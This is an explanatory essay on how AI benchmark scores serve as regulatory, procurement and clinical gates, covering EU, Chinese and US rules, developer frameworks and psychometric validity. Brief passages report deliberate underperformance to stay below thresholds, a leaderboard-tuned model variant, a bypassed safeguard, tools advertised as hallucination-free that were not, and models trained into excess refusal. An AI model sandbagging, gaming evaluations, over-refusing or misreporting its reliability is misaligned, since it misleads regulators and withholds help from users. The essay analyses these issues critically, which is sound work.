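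*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research service, recommends combining many benchmarks into a single capability measure using principal components analysis, a relative of Spearman's method. This would measure capability more directly than counting operations does. As with other general factors, the result would depend partly on which models and benchmarks the analyst includes, and somebody would still have to choose the cut-off.

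Developers want a high score on a leaderboard, but at a benchmark gate of this kind a high score brings expense, so they have a reason to want a low one. The parents whom Binet suspected of coaching a child to fail had a similar motive. A developer hardly needs to cheat to get a low score, since it can use a poor prompt or stop after one attempt.

If the Commission wrongly puts a harmless model in the class, the developer pays for tests and paperwork but can keep selling it. If it misses a dangerous model, people who had no part in the decision bear the harm. That is a fair argument for a low threshold, though the expense will be harder on a small developer near it than on a large one.

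### Political values in the Chinese standard

China's rules cover much more of what a model writes. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is a national standard for services that offer generative AI to the public, in force since November 2025. It supports the filing system under which services that could shape public opinion must register with the authorities. The drafters included state institutes, universities, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and some of the companies that take the test, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

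The provider builds its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it at least once a month. The questions must cover 31 types of risk. A reference appendix describes how to draw at least 1,000 questions at random for people to mark and at least 1,000 for software to mark. At least 90 per cent of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

Since each company writes its own questions, a score of 93 per cent for one service and 91 for another does not show which is safer. Passing also shows little about individual risks. The question bank needs at least 50 questions on each of 17 types of political and discriminatory content, and at least 20 on each of the other 14 types. In a bank of 2,000, these minimums account for 1,130 questions, and the provider chooses the subjects of the other 870. If the bank had only 20 questions on endangering a person's physical or mental health,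 a service could answer all 20 dangerously and still score 99 per cent by answering everything else safely.

The appendix adds a second test, which checks when a model refuses to answer. One bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and another holds at least 500 that it should answer. The evaluator draws at least 300 from each. The model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and at most 5 per cent of the second. Testing both groups is sensible because a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe.

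The second bank must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The model has to give acceptable answers to these, so a company cannot simply have it decline to discuss them. The first category of risk, content that violates "socialist core values", includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image, as well as terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography.

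Many of the other risks, such as discrimination by sex or age, defamation and breaches of privacy, would appear on a list made almost anywhere. The political items are different in kind. If a model accurately describes an event that embarrasses the government and an examiner marks the answer as harming the national image, the test may be measuring what its makers intended. A reader outside China would be wrong to treat the result as a general measure of safety.

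A model that wrongly passes can expose users to harmful advice and the company to punishment. Wrongly failing a model delays its release, and companies that fear this will probably train their models to be more cautious than the rules require, which makes them less helpful to users who want a direct answer. It is unclear how strictly officials apply the standard. The Georgetown University centre that translated it questions how enforceable its stricter parts are in such a competitive industry. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also test models with their own questions, which are not public.

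### "Unbiased" AI for the US government

The United States answers the same questions very differently, through federal purchasing. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires language models that agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies how to apply these two principles in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

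Each agency decides whether a model complies. It must ask the seller for an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. The summary often contains benchmark scores, but the memo does not name a benchmark or set a minimum score. An agency may ask for more, including the results of the seller's own bias tests. It may also ask whether the developer changed the model to satisfy a foreign government, which would cover changes made for the Chinese standard or the EU's Act.

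Compliance is therefore largely a matter of paperwork. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out that the guidance bars no particular model. Under the guidance, agencies should make the requirements contractual conditions of eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation. The Department of Energy (2026) tells its contracting staff that they must include the principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models.

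The values are as political as those in China's standard but much less detailed. The president's order gave "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) as its example of an ideological dogma. The memo leaves that example out of its version of the principle, so each agency has to work out what counts as dogma. The values also apply only to what the government buys. A company can still sell any model to the public, whereas a chatbot offered to the Chinese public has to meet the standard's list.

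One test the memo suggests is to give a model pairs of prompts on political topics. An evaluator could ask for the best case for a tax cut and the best case against it, then compare how helpful the two answers are. This is a reasonable check on even-handedness, but it works badly where one side has the facts wrong. A model that gives matching answers for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism will look neutral while failing the truth-seeking principle. Whoever writes the pairs has to decide which disputes are open, and the result depends mostly on that decision.

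Without a fixed test, sellers can't train their models to pass it. But they also can't know in advance whether their models comply, and two agencies can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A seller loses a contract if its model is wrongly failed, and the people who depend on an agency's work are harmed if a model is wrongly passed. Lawfare mentions that the Food and Drug Administration reportedly uses a language model to help review clinical protocols and choose targets for inspection, where a factual error would matter more than a slanted answer about taxes. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

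### A review whose criteria are secret

For the most capable American models, the more important check now comes before release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026, directed officials to build a classified process for benchmarking AI models' hacking abilities. The process includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above it after consulting other officials. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

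The order describes this as voluntary and states that it does not authorise any licensing requirement. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner adds that basic matters remain unknown because the government has not published its framework, including which models it covers, who may see the framework, and whether companies may share models with foreign governments.

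Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from leaks. In early August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either the capabilities or the risks. Open models, which anyone can download, are exempt. In September a source told Axios that the definition amounts to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Officials did not let company staff photograph the final text at the meeting where they presented it, so some participants have been working from memory.

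Those who were not invited know even less, and Fortune (2026) reports that smaller AI laboratories are unhappy about it. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The records total 60 pages and include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement with the non-profit in September.

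The government has good reason to keep the questions in its hacking test secret, because published questions would soon end up in training data and might teach attackers something. It could still say which abilities it tests and how many a model needs, just as examination boards publish the syllabus and the pass mark but keep their papers secret. At present, no outsider can check whether the test predicts real attacks, and Tech Policy Press criticises the order for relying on a "classified yardstick".

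Events that June explain why many people doubt that the process is voluntary. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which did not return until 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary and says it was based on no formal test or agreed threshold, but was apparently prompted by a report from Amazon that someone had bypassed a model's safeguards. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch, as Conner recounts in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

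The Center often criticizes the administration, but Conner concedes there that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. A company that has just watched a competitor lose its two best products is unlikely to treat a request as optional, though the sequence of events does not prove that OpenAI feared the same treatment. Defenders of benchmarks can cite the Anthropic case in their favour, because with even a mediocre test and a published threshold, the company would have known what it had to fix.

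If the NSA wrongly leaves a model out, hackers could use it to attack hospitals and banks. If it wrongly holds one back, the developer loses sales, and hospitals and banks may lose a tool for finding weaknesses in their own systems. Exempting open models further limits the protection, because hackers can download them regardless of the NSA's assessment.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

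The leading developers set up their own checks before the government did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that describes dangerous abilities and the precautions the company will take if a model acquires them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release if a model reaches a "high" level of ability, and during development as well if it reaches a "critical" level. An internal group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who make the decision.

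The thresholds are written descriptions, and no benchmark score corresponds to them directly. In OpenAI's 2025 version, a model reaches the high level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could do with the tools of 2021. The year sets the baseline for comparison, much as a norm group does for a test. If the company had chosen 2025, the same model would appear to add less, because the baseline would include help from earlier chatbots. Fixing an early date is more cautious, and it keeps the standard from loosening as new models are released.

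Somebody then has to turn the description into tests. A company might ask a model hundreds of questions about laboratory work, or give volunteers a task with and without its help. If the model does well on the questions but volunteers who use it make little progress, the company's leaders must decide which result to believe. Anthropic faced similar uncertainty in May 2025. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed stricter safeguards, but could no longer rule it out, so it released the model with them, in effect judging that a missed danger would be worse than an unnecessary precaution.

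Crossing a threshold does not normally stop a release. Axios reports that OpenAI's Astra was the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk, and OpenAI released it. The threshold determined which safeguards the model needed. The public has to trust that those safeguards work, which is a separate question from how dangerous the model would be without them.

The weakness of these gates is that one company picks the threshold, designs the test, marks it and profits from the result. A false alarm loses the company time and sales, while most of the harm from a missed danger would fall on other people. But nobody outside the company knows the model as well. Outsiders can also spot a lapse more easily when a company has published its threshold in advance than when it decides case by case. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish such frameworks,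 which makes the gate partly formal, but still lets them choose the threshold.

### Doctors as the answer key

Utah suspends some of its rules for selected companies so that their AI systems can do work the law normally reserves for doctors. In the first prescribing pilot, Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. Politico reported in January 2026 that the company had compared its system with doctors on 500 urgent care cases, and that the treatment plans matched 99.2 per cent of the time. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine.

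That figure leaves four cases in 500 without a match. Those cases could be trivial or serious, since a different brand of painkiller and a missed heart attack each count as one disagreement. And because the doctors' answers are treated as correct, the system gets full marks when it repeats a doctor's mistake and loses marks when it avoids one.

Agreement can be especially misleading for renewals, because most requests are routine. If doctors approve 98 out of every 100, a program that approves everything would agree with them 98 per cent of the time but miss every patient who should have been refused. A better check would report separately how often the system catches those patients. Urgent care cases also differ from renewals, because they involve a new complaint rather than a request for more of the same tablets.

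Becker's Hospital Review reports that a system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne in a pilot that began in October 2026. The pilot relies on supervision that loosens in stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, checks decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

If doctors find no serious mistake in the first 100 patients, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 per cent. If they find none in 500, the limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. Even that rate would be alarming for a heart drug, but this system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Limiting the harm a mistake can do is often easier than proving that mistakes are rare. The stages protect patients only if bad results can delay the next one.

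Patients bear the harm if Utah trusts a bad system, but they also wait longer and pay more to see a doctor if it rejects a good one. The delay and expense matter in places with few doctors, though they seldom make the news.

### Buying from the top of the leaderboard

Private companies can buy whichever AI systems they like, so benchmarks influence their choices mostly informally. Branford and Kraft describe managers choosing models by their scores, but large firms seldom rely on scores alone. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers about how they buy AI, and described public leaderboards as a first filter, followed by trials on the company's own work.

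Using benchmark scores as a first filter still imposes a cut-off. A firm that tries only the top five models will never find out that the eighth was the best at reading its invoices, and the gap between fifth and eighth may be smaller than the error in the scores. The developer of the eighth model loses a sale and has no way of knowing why, whereas Duke Power's applicants knew which test had kept them out.

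The top-ranked model may also differ from the one customers can get. On the site LMArena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second there, but Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation. When the version that customers could download was added, it ranked 32nd. A buyer who trusted the ranking instead of spending an afternoon testing the model would have paid to build a product on the wrong one and given customers weaker answers.

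A leaderboard rank becomes a formal requirement when someone writes it into a contract or tender, for example by accepting bids only for models in the top ten. The people who run the leaderboard then help decide who may bid, although they never agreed to this and may not know about the tender. When they replace a test or change how tests are weighted, some models can become eligible and others ineligible, even though the models haven't changed.

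## What would make a score fit to decide on?

An agency that accepts bids only for models in a leaderboard's top ten assumes that the ranks reflect some ability of the models, and that this ability matters for the agency's work. The people who run the leaderboard can supply evidence for the first assumption. They haven't seen the tender, so the agency has to find evidence for the second.

Psychologists faced this problem with tests for people, and most of them stopped treating validity as a property of the test itself. Samuel Messick saw it as a judgement about what a score means and how people use it. He wanted that judgement to be based on the test's content, how people arrive at their answers, how scores relate to outside measures, and the consequences of using the test.

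Michael Kane, another measurement specialist, turned this idea into a procedure, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies to machine learning. The person who wants to use a score first writes down every step from the test-taker's answers to the final decision, along with the assumptions each step needs. They then look for evidence for and against each assumption, and more ambitious claims need more evidence.

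Truong and Koyejo describe a single step of inference from data (a model answered 47 of 60 questions correctly) to a claim (it has a certain level of ability). The step relies on a warrant, the belief that the test measures that ability. The warrant needs its own support, such as evidence that the ability estimate stays stable when the questions change.

Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the meaning of a score and the justification for using it are incompatible concerns, and that calling both "validity" has held the field back. Separating them suits AI benchmarks quite well, because the people who make a benchmark are seldom the people who act on its scores. But a buyer needs both kinds of evidence, whatever they are called.

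### A law firm buys a research tool

Suppose a law firm is deciding whether its lawyers may use an AI research tool. The tool's model scored 90 per cent on a benchmark of legal questions that supplies the text needed to answer each one.

The first link, from the answers to the score, holds if the answer key is right and the questions are a fair sample of their kind. The firm could check it by asking two of its lawyers to re-mark some of the answers.

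The second link is from the score to an ability. The result fits the claim that the model is good at legal research, but it fits equally well the claim that the model is good at answering questions about a text it has been given. Telling the two apart requires questions for which the model has to find the current law itself, not more questions of the same kind.

This link has already failed in practice. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) recounts that companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools look up documents before answering. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17 per cent of queries.

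The third link, from ability to decision, is the weakest for this firm. If the lawyers make 10,000 queries a year and 17 per cent of the answers contain something made up, they get 1,700 such answers. 85 of those get through if the lawyers catch 95 per cent, and 680 if they catch 60 per cent. Testing the tool alone cannot measure the catch rate, which depends on how busy the lawyers are and how much they trust the tool. The firm also has to judge how bad a missed error would be.

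Kane's rule is that strong evidence for one link does not make up for weak evidence for another. Reynolds adds that links may not fit together even when each is well supported. Suppose the firm finds that its lawyers catch 95 per cent of the mistakes in memos by junior colleagues. A case invented by the tool, with a plausible name and date, may be harder to spot than a junior's mistake, so the firm cannot simply combine this figure with the benchmark score. It would do better to give some lawyers the tool for a month and check their finished work, which tests the whole arrangement and makes the benchmark largely unnecessary. A regulator who must decide before release often cannot run such a trial.

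### What benchmark makers report

Evidence for the first two links should come mainly from benchmark makers, and Bean and colleagues checked how often they provide it. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for those that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed the 2,189 results to 522, and 29 experts reviewed those and kept 445. Each of these papers went to one expert, who recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its makers drew from it.

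| | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Define it in a widely accepted way | about 41% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Offer some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Use error estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

These percentages are approximate. A second expert coded 46 of the papers, and agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that means agreeing about 76 per cent of the time. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some that buyers rely on.

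Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define what they want to measure, avoid measuring anything else, choose items that represent the whole task, and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They also recommend checking for leaked questions, comparing models statistically, analysing the errors models make, and arguing for the benchmark's validity. By these standards, GSM8K does fairly well as a test of school mathematics but less well as a test of logical reasoning.

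Following this advice would strengthen the first two links but do little for the third, because a benchmark's makers cannot foresee every decision it will be used for. The usual remedies for scores used in decisions have the same limit, since each leaves a judgement to whoever runs the approval process.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs | What somebody must still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
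| Results for each group | An average that hides a badly served group | More test cases, and personal data | Which groups to compare, and what gap to accept |
| Screening items for DIF | Single questions that are unfair to one group | Large samples and discarded questions | Whether a flagged question is faulty |
| Rankings under several weightings | A result that depends on one formula | Very little | Which weightings are reasonable |
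| Error bars and a second look | Verdicts that depend on luck | More questions and a delay | Who gets the benefit of the doubt |
| Formal standard-setting | A pass mark nobody can explain | A panel's time | What counts as barely good enough |
| Several metrics | Faults that accuracy misses | More tests, and results that are harder to read | How to trade one metric for another |

### The Golden Rule settlement

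A dispute over an American insurance exam led to the publication of results for each group and the use of a cruder alternative to DIF screening. In 1975 Illinois adopted a licensing exam for insurance agents made by ETS. The next year the Golden Rule Insurance Company and five people who had failed the exam sued ETS and the state, alleging racial bias. The parties settled in November 1984.

The settlement required ETS to publish results by race, which neither ETS nor the state had collected in Illinois before. *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing* (Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt, 1989) gives the first full figures. In 1985, 83 per cent of white candidates and 59 per cent of Black candidates passed the life insurance exam. On the accident and health exam, the rates were 74 and 41 per cent. For nine years, nobody had been required to look at these gaps. Publishing the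 results changed that, though it could not explain the gaps.

The settlement also changed how ETS chose questions. According to *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit* (Toch, 1984), ETS had to prefer questions that at least 40 per cent of both Black and white candidates answered correctly, and on which the two groups' success rates differed by less than 15 points. It could use other questions only when it ran short of these. The rule applied separately within each topic, so it did not change what the exam covered.

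The argument for the rule is that if two questions test the same knowledge equally well, it is fairer to use the one with the smaller gap. Shapiro and colleagues, who had advised or represented the insurance company, point out that this works whether or not the larger gap comes from bias. They had reason to distrust the alternatives, because nobody had a sound measure of how well insurance agents did their jobs, and DIF analysis cannot find a fault that runs through a whole test.

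They also show how ordinary test-making can spread a bias. Test makers prefer questions whose results agree with the total score. If 20 questions in 100 are unfair to one group, that unfairness is part of the total. Those 20 will then tend to agree best with the total, so the test makers will keep them for the next edition.

ETS's president, Gregory Anrig, said in 1987 that he had made a mistake in agreeing to the settlement. Critics objected that the rule treats any gap as a fault. Even a perfectly fair test can produce a gap. Suppose the Rasch model holds, a typical member of group A has an ability of 0.5, and a typical member of group B, who went to worse schools, has an ability of −0.5.

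| Question's difficulty | Group A correct | Group B correct | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (very easy) | 97% | 92% | 5 |
| −2 (easy) | 92% | 82% | 11 |
| 0 (medium) | 62% | 38% | 24 |
| 3 (very hard) | 8% | 3% | 5 |

On each of the four questions, equally able people are equally likely to answer correctly. The rule rejects the medium question for its gap and the very hard one for its low success rates. This leaves only easy questions, which provide little information about candidates of average ability.

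Some of this damage has appeared in real tests. Linn and Drasgow applied the rule to the SAT, and only 25 of 85 verbal questions qualified (*Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction*, 1987). Hackett, Holland and colleagues built two short tests with small racial gaps while keeping the content and average difficulty the same (*Test Construction Manipulating Score Differences Between Black and White Examinees*, 1987). Reliability, the consistency of the scores, fell from 0.77 to 0.71 on one test and from 0.69 to 0.58 on the other. Tesh applied the rule to tests taken by 1,807 school students in Georgia (*Conceptualizations of test bias and adverse impact*, 1990). The racial gap shrank, but the tests became less reliable and predicted later scores less well, and she found no consistent reduction in bias.

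The insurance exam itself seems to have been harmed less. Shapiro and colleagues report that its questions agreed with the total score as well as before. Black candidates' pass rates rose between 1985 and 1987, while white candidates' hardly changed. This comparison allows for candidates' education, but other differences between the 1985 and 1987 candidates could have contributed to the rise. Anrig wrote in 1987 that the results did not suggest any rise, but he may not have seen the full figures for that year. It was the first year in which the general paper used only the new forms.

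The campaign group FairTest calls the new exam "fairer, not easier" in *Ten Years of Progress Toward Assessment Reform*. Shapiro and colleagues' figures partly support this. On average, white candidates answered 70 per cent of the general life insurance questions correctly on the old forms and 71 per cent on the new ones. On the state questions, their average rose from 65 to 76 per cent, although there was only one new form.

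The best version of the rule is probably the one the psychologist Lloyd Bond proposed, according to Tesh. He rejected the fixed limits of 40 and 15 but would let test makers consider the gap when choosing between otherwise equally good questions. His version is still supported by the strongest argument for the settlement, and it doesn't throw out good questions. It won't remove gaps that come from unequal schooling, to which the National Council on Measurement in Education's *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2025) attributes differences in test performance.

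The settlement's rule would be much worse for many AI tests. A face recognition test grades the software, not the people in the photographs. Removing the photographs of Black women on which the software does worst would make it look fairer, but it would be just as likely to misidentify Black women.

DIF screening is more promising. Truong and Koyejo suggest it for questions that may favour certain models because of their training data. If one company's models do unexpectedly well on a question, the question may have leaked, and the evaluator should then drop it. But the company may instead have taught its models the subject properly, and the statistics look the same in both cases.

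### Several metrics and several weightings

Stanford University's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is the best-known attempt to replace one metric with several. When it began in 2022, it reported accuracy and six other qualities, including toxicity, efficiency and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is often right but just as confident when it is wrong scores well on accuracy and badly on calibration.

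HELM has since become a family of leaderboards for different purposes. Truong and Koyejo use five of its collections, including a safety benchmark and a set of Thai examinations, which together cover 172 models and more than 217,000 questions. But readers still want to know which model is best. The early leaderboards ranked models by how often they beat the others, so adding a weak model could change the order at the top. A newer one, HELM Capabilities, instead averages the scores on five benchmarks, which avoids this problem but gives all five equal weight.

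Once the scores exist, publishing rankings under several weightings takes almost no extra work. If one system scores higher than another on every part, it ranks higher under any set of positive weights, so the choice of weights doesn't affect their order. When the order does change, readers learn that the choice of system depends on what they care about. The publisher can still leave out an inconvenient weighting, so it is safer to publish the score on each part and let readers apply their own weights.

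### Setting the pass mark

The Angoff method is a common way to set a pass mark for professional exams. A panel of experts imagines a candidate who is just good enough to pass, and each expert estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The experts usually compare their estimates, look at some real results and revise. Each expert's estimates are then added up to give a pass mark, and the panel takes the average of these marks.

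Suppose a panel of doctors sets a pass mark for software that sorts patients by urgency. The test has 20 emergencies and 80 minor cases. The doctors think a barely acceptable system would get 95 per cent of the emergencies and 75 per cent of the minor cases right, so the pass mark is 0.95 × 20 + 0.75 × 80 = 79. A system that gets every minor case right and misses every emergency would score 80 and pass. The doctors can prevent this by setting a separate minimum for emergencies, but only if they notice that they need one.

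The method also relies on experience that nobody has with AI. A doctor who has taught for twenty years has met many students who were only just good enough, and knows what they find hard. Different things are hard for language models, as NIST discovered when it compared question writers' difficulty labels with models' results. Panels could instead judge how often the job requires a correct answer to each kind of question. The doctors can do that without knowing anything about language models, though they may disagree.

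### A second look near the line

Some systems near a pass mark will pass or fail by luck, as some people do with IQ cut-offs. If a system gets 76 per cent on 500 independent questions, the 95 per cent range runs from about 72 to 80, so a pass mark of 75 falls well inside it. An evaluator can ask more questions before deciding, but it would take about 7,000 to show that a score of 76 is really above 75. At some point it is more sensible to stop testing and use a rule for doubtful cases. If a wrong approval could kill somebody, the rule should probably be to refuse approval.

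Retests must also cover systems that narrowly pass, not only those that narrowly fail. Suppose the pass mark is 75 and a system's true score is 73. On a 500-question test, it has about a 16 per cent chance of passing. If its developer may take up to three fresh tests and keep the best result, the chance rises to 40 per cent. Retesting every system near the pass mark and combining all of each system's results avoids this advantage.

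### The case for one number

A single number with a published pass mark still has advantages. Anyone can understand it, a buyer can compare twenty systems in a minute, and the person deciding has less room to favour a friend. Shapiro and colleagues complain that test makers' appeals to human judgement can hide the lack of a precise standard, and they praise the settlement's limits for being "objective and self-executing".

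The settlement's history supports them, because the settlement left ETS some discretion, which ETS used. According to Toch, the company's lawyer said of the new way of building tests, "We will do it at our own option." Shapiro and colleagues report that ETS then apparently put its usual criteria ahead of reducing the gap. On the general life insurance questions, the average gap per question fell only from about 11 points to 9.

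Six metrics give an official much more discretion than that. Suppose two systems compete and each is equally likely to win on any metric, independently of the others. The chance that one system wins on all six is 1 in 32. Otherwise, the official can find weights that favour either system and defend them afterwards. Real metrics tend to agree more than this, but close competitors will still often each win on some metrics.

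A hospital can use a formula to decide without adding every result into one total. For example, it could require a minimum score on emergencies and then rank the systems that meet it by a single average. Publishing the formula before seeing the results protects applicants. If the pass mark was 79 and the hospital turns down a company that scored 81, the company can prove that the hospital broke its own rule. That would be very hard to prove if the hospital had decided through a private discussion of six charts.
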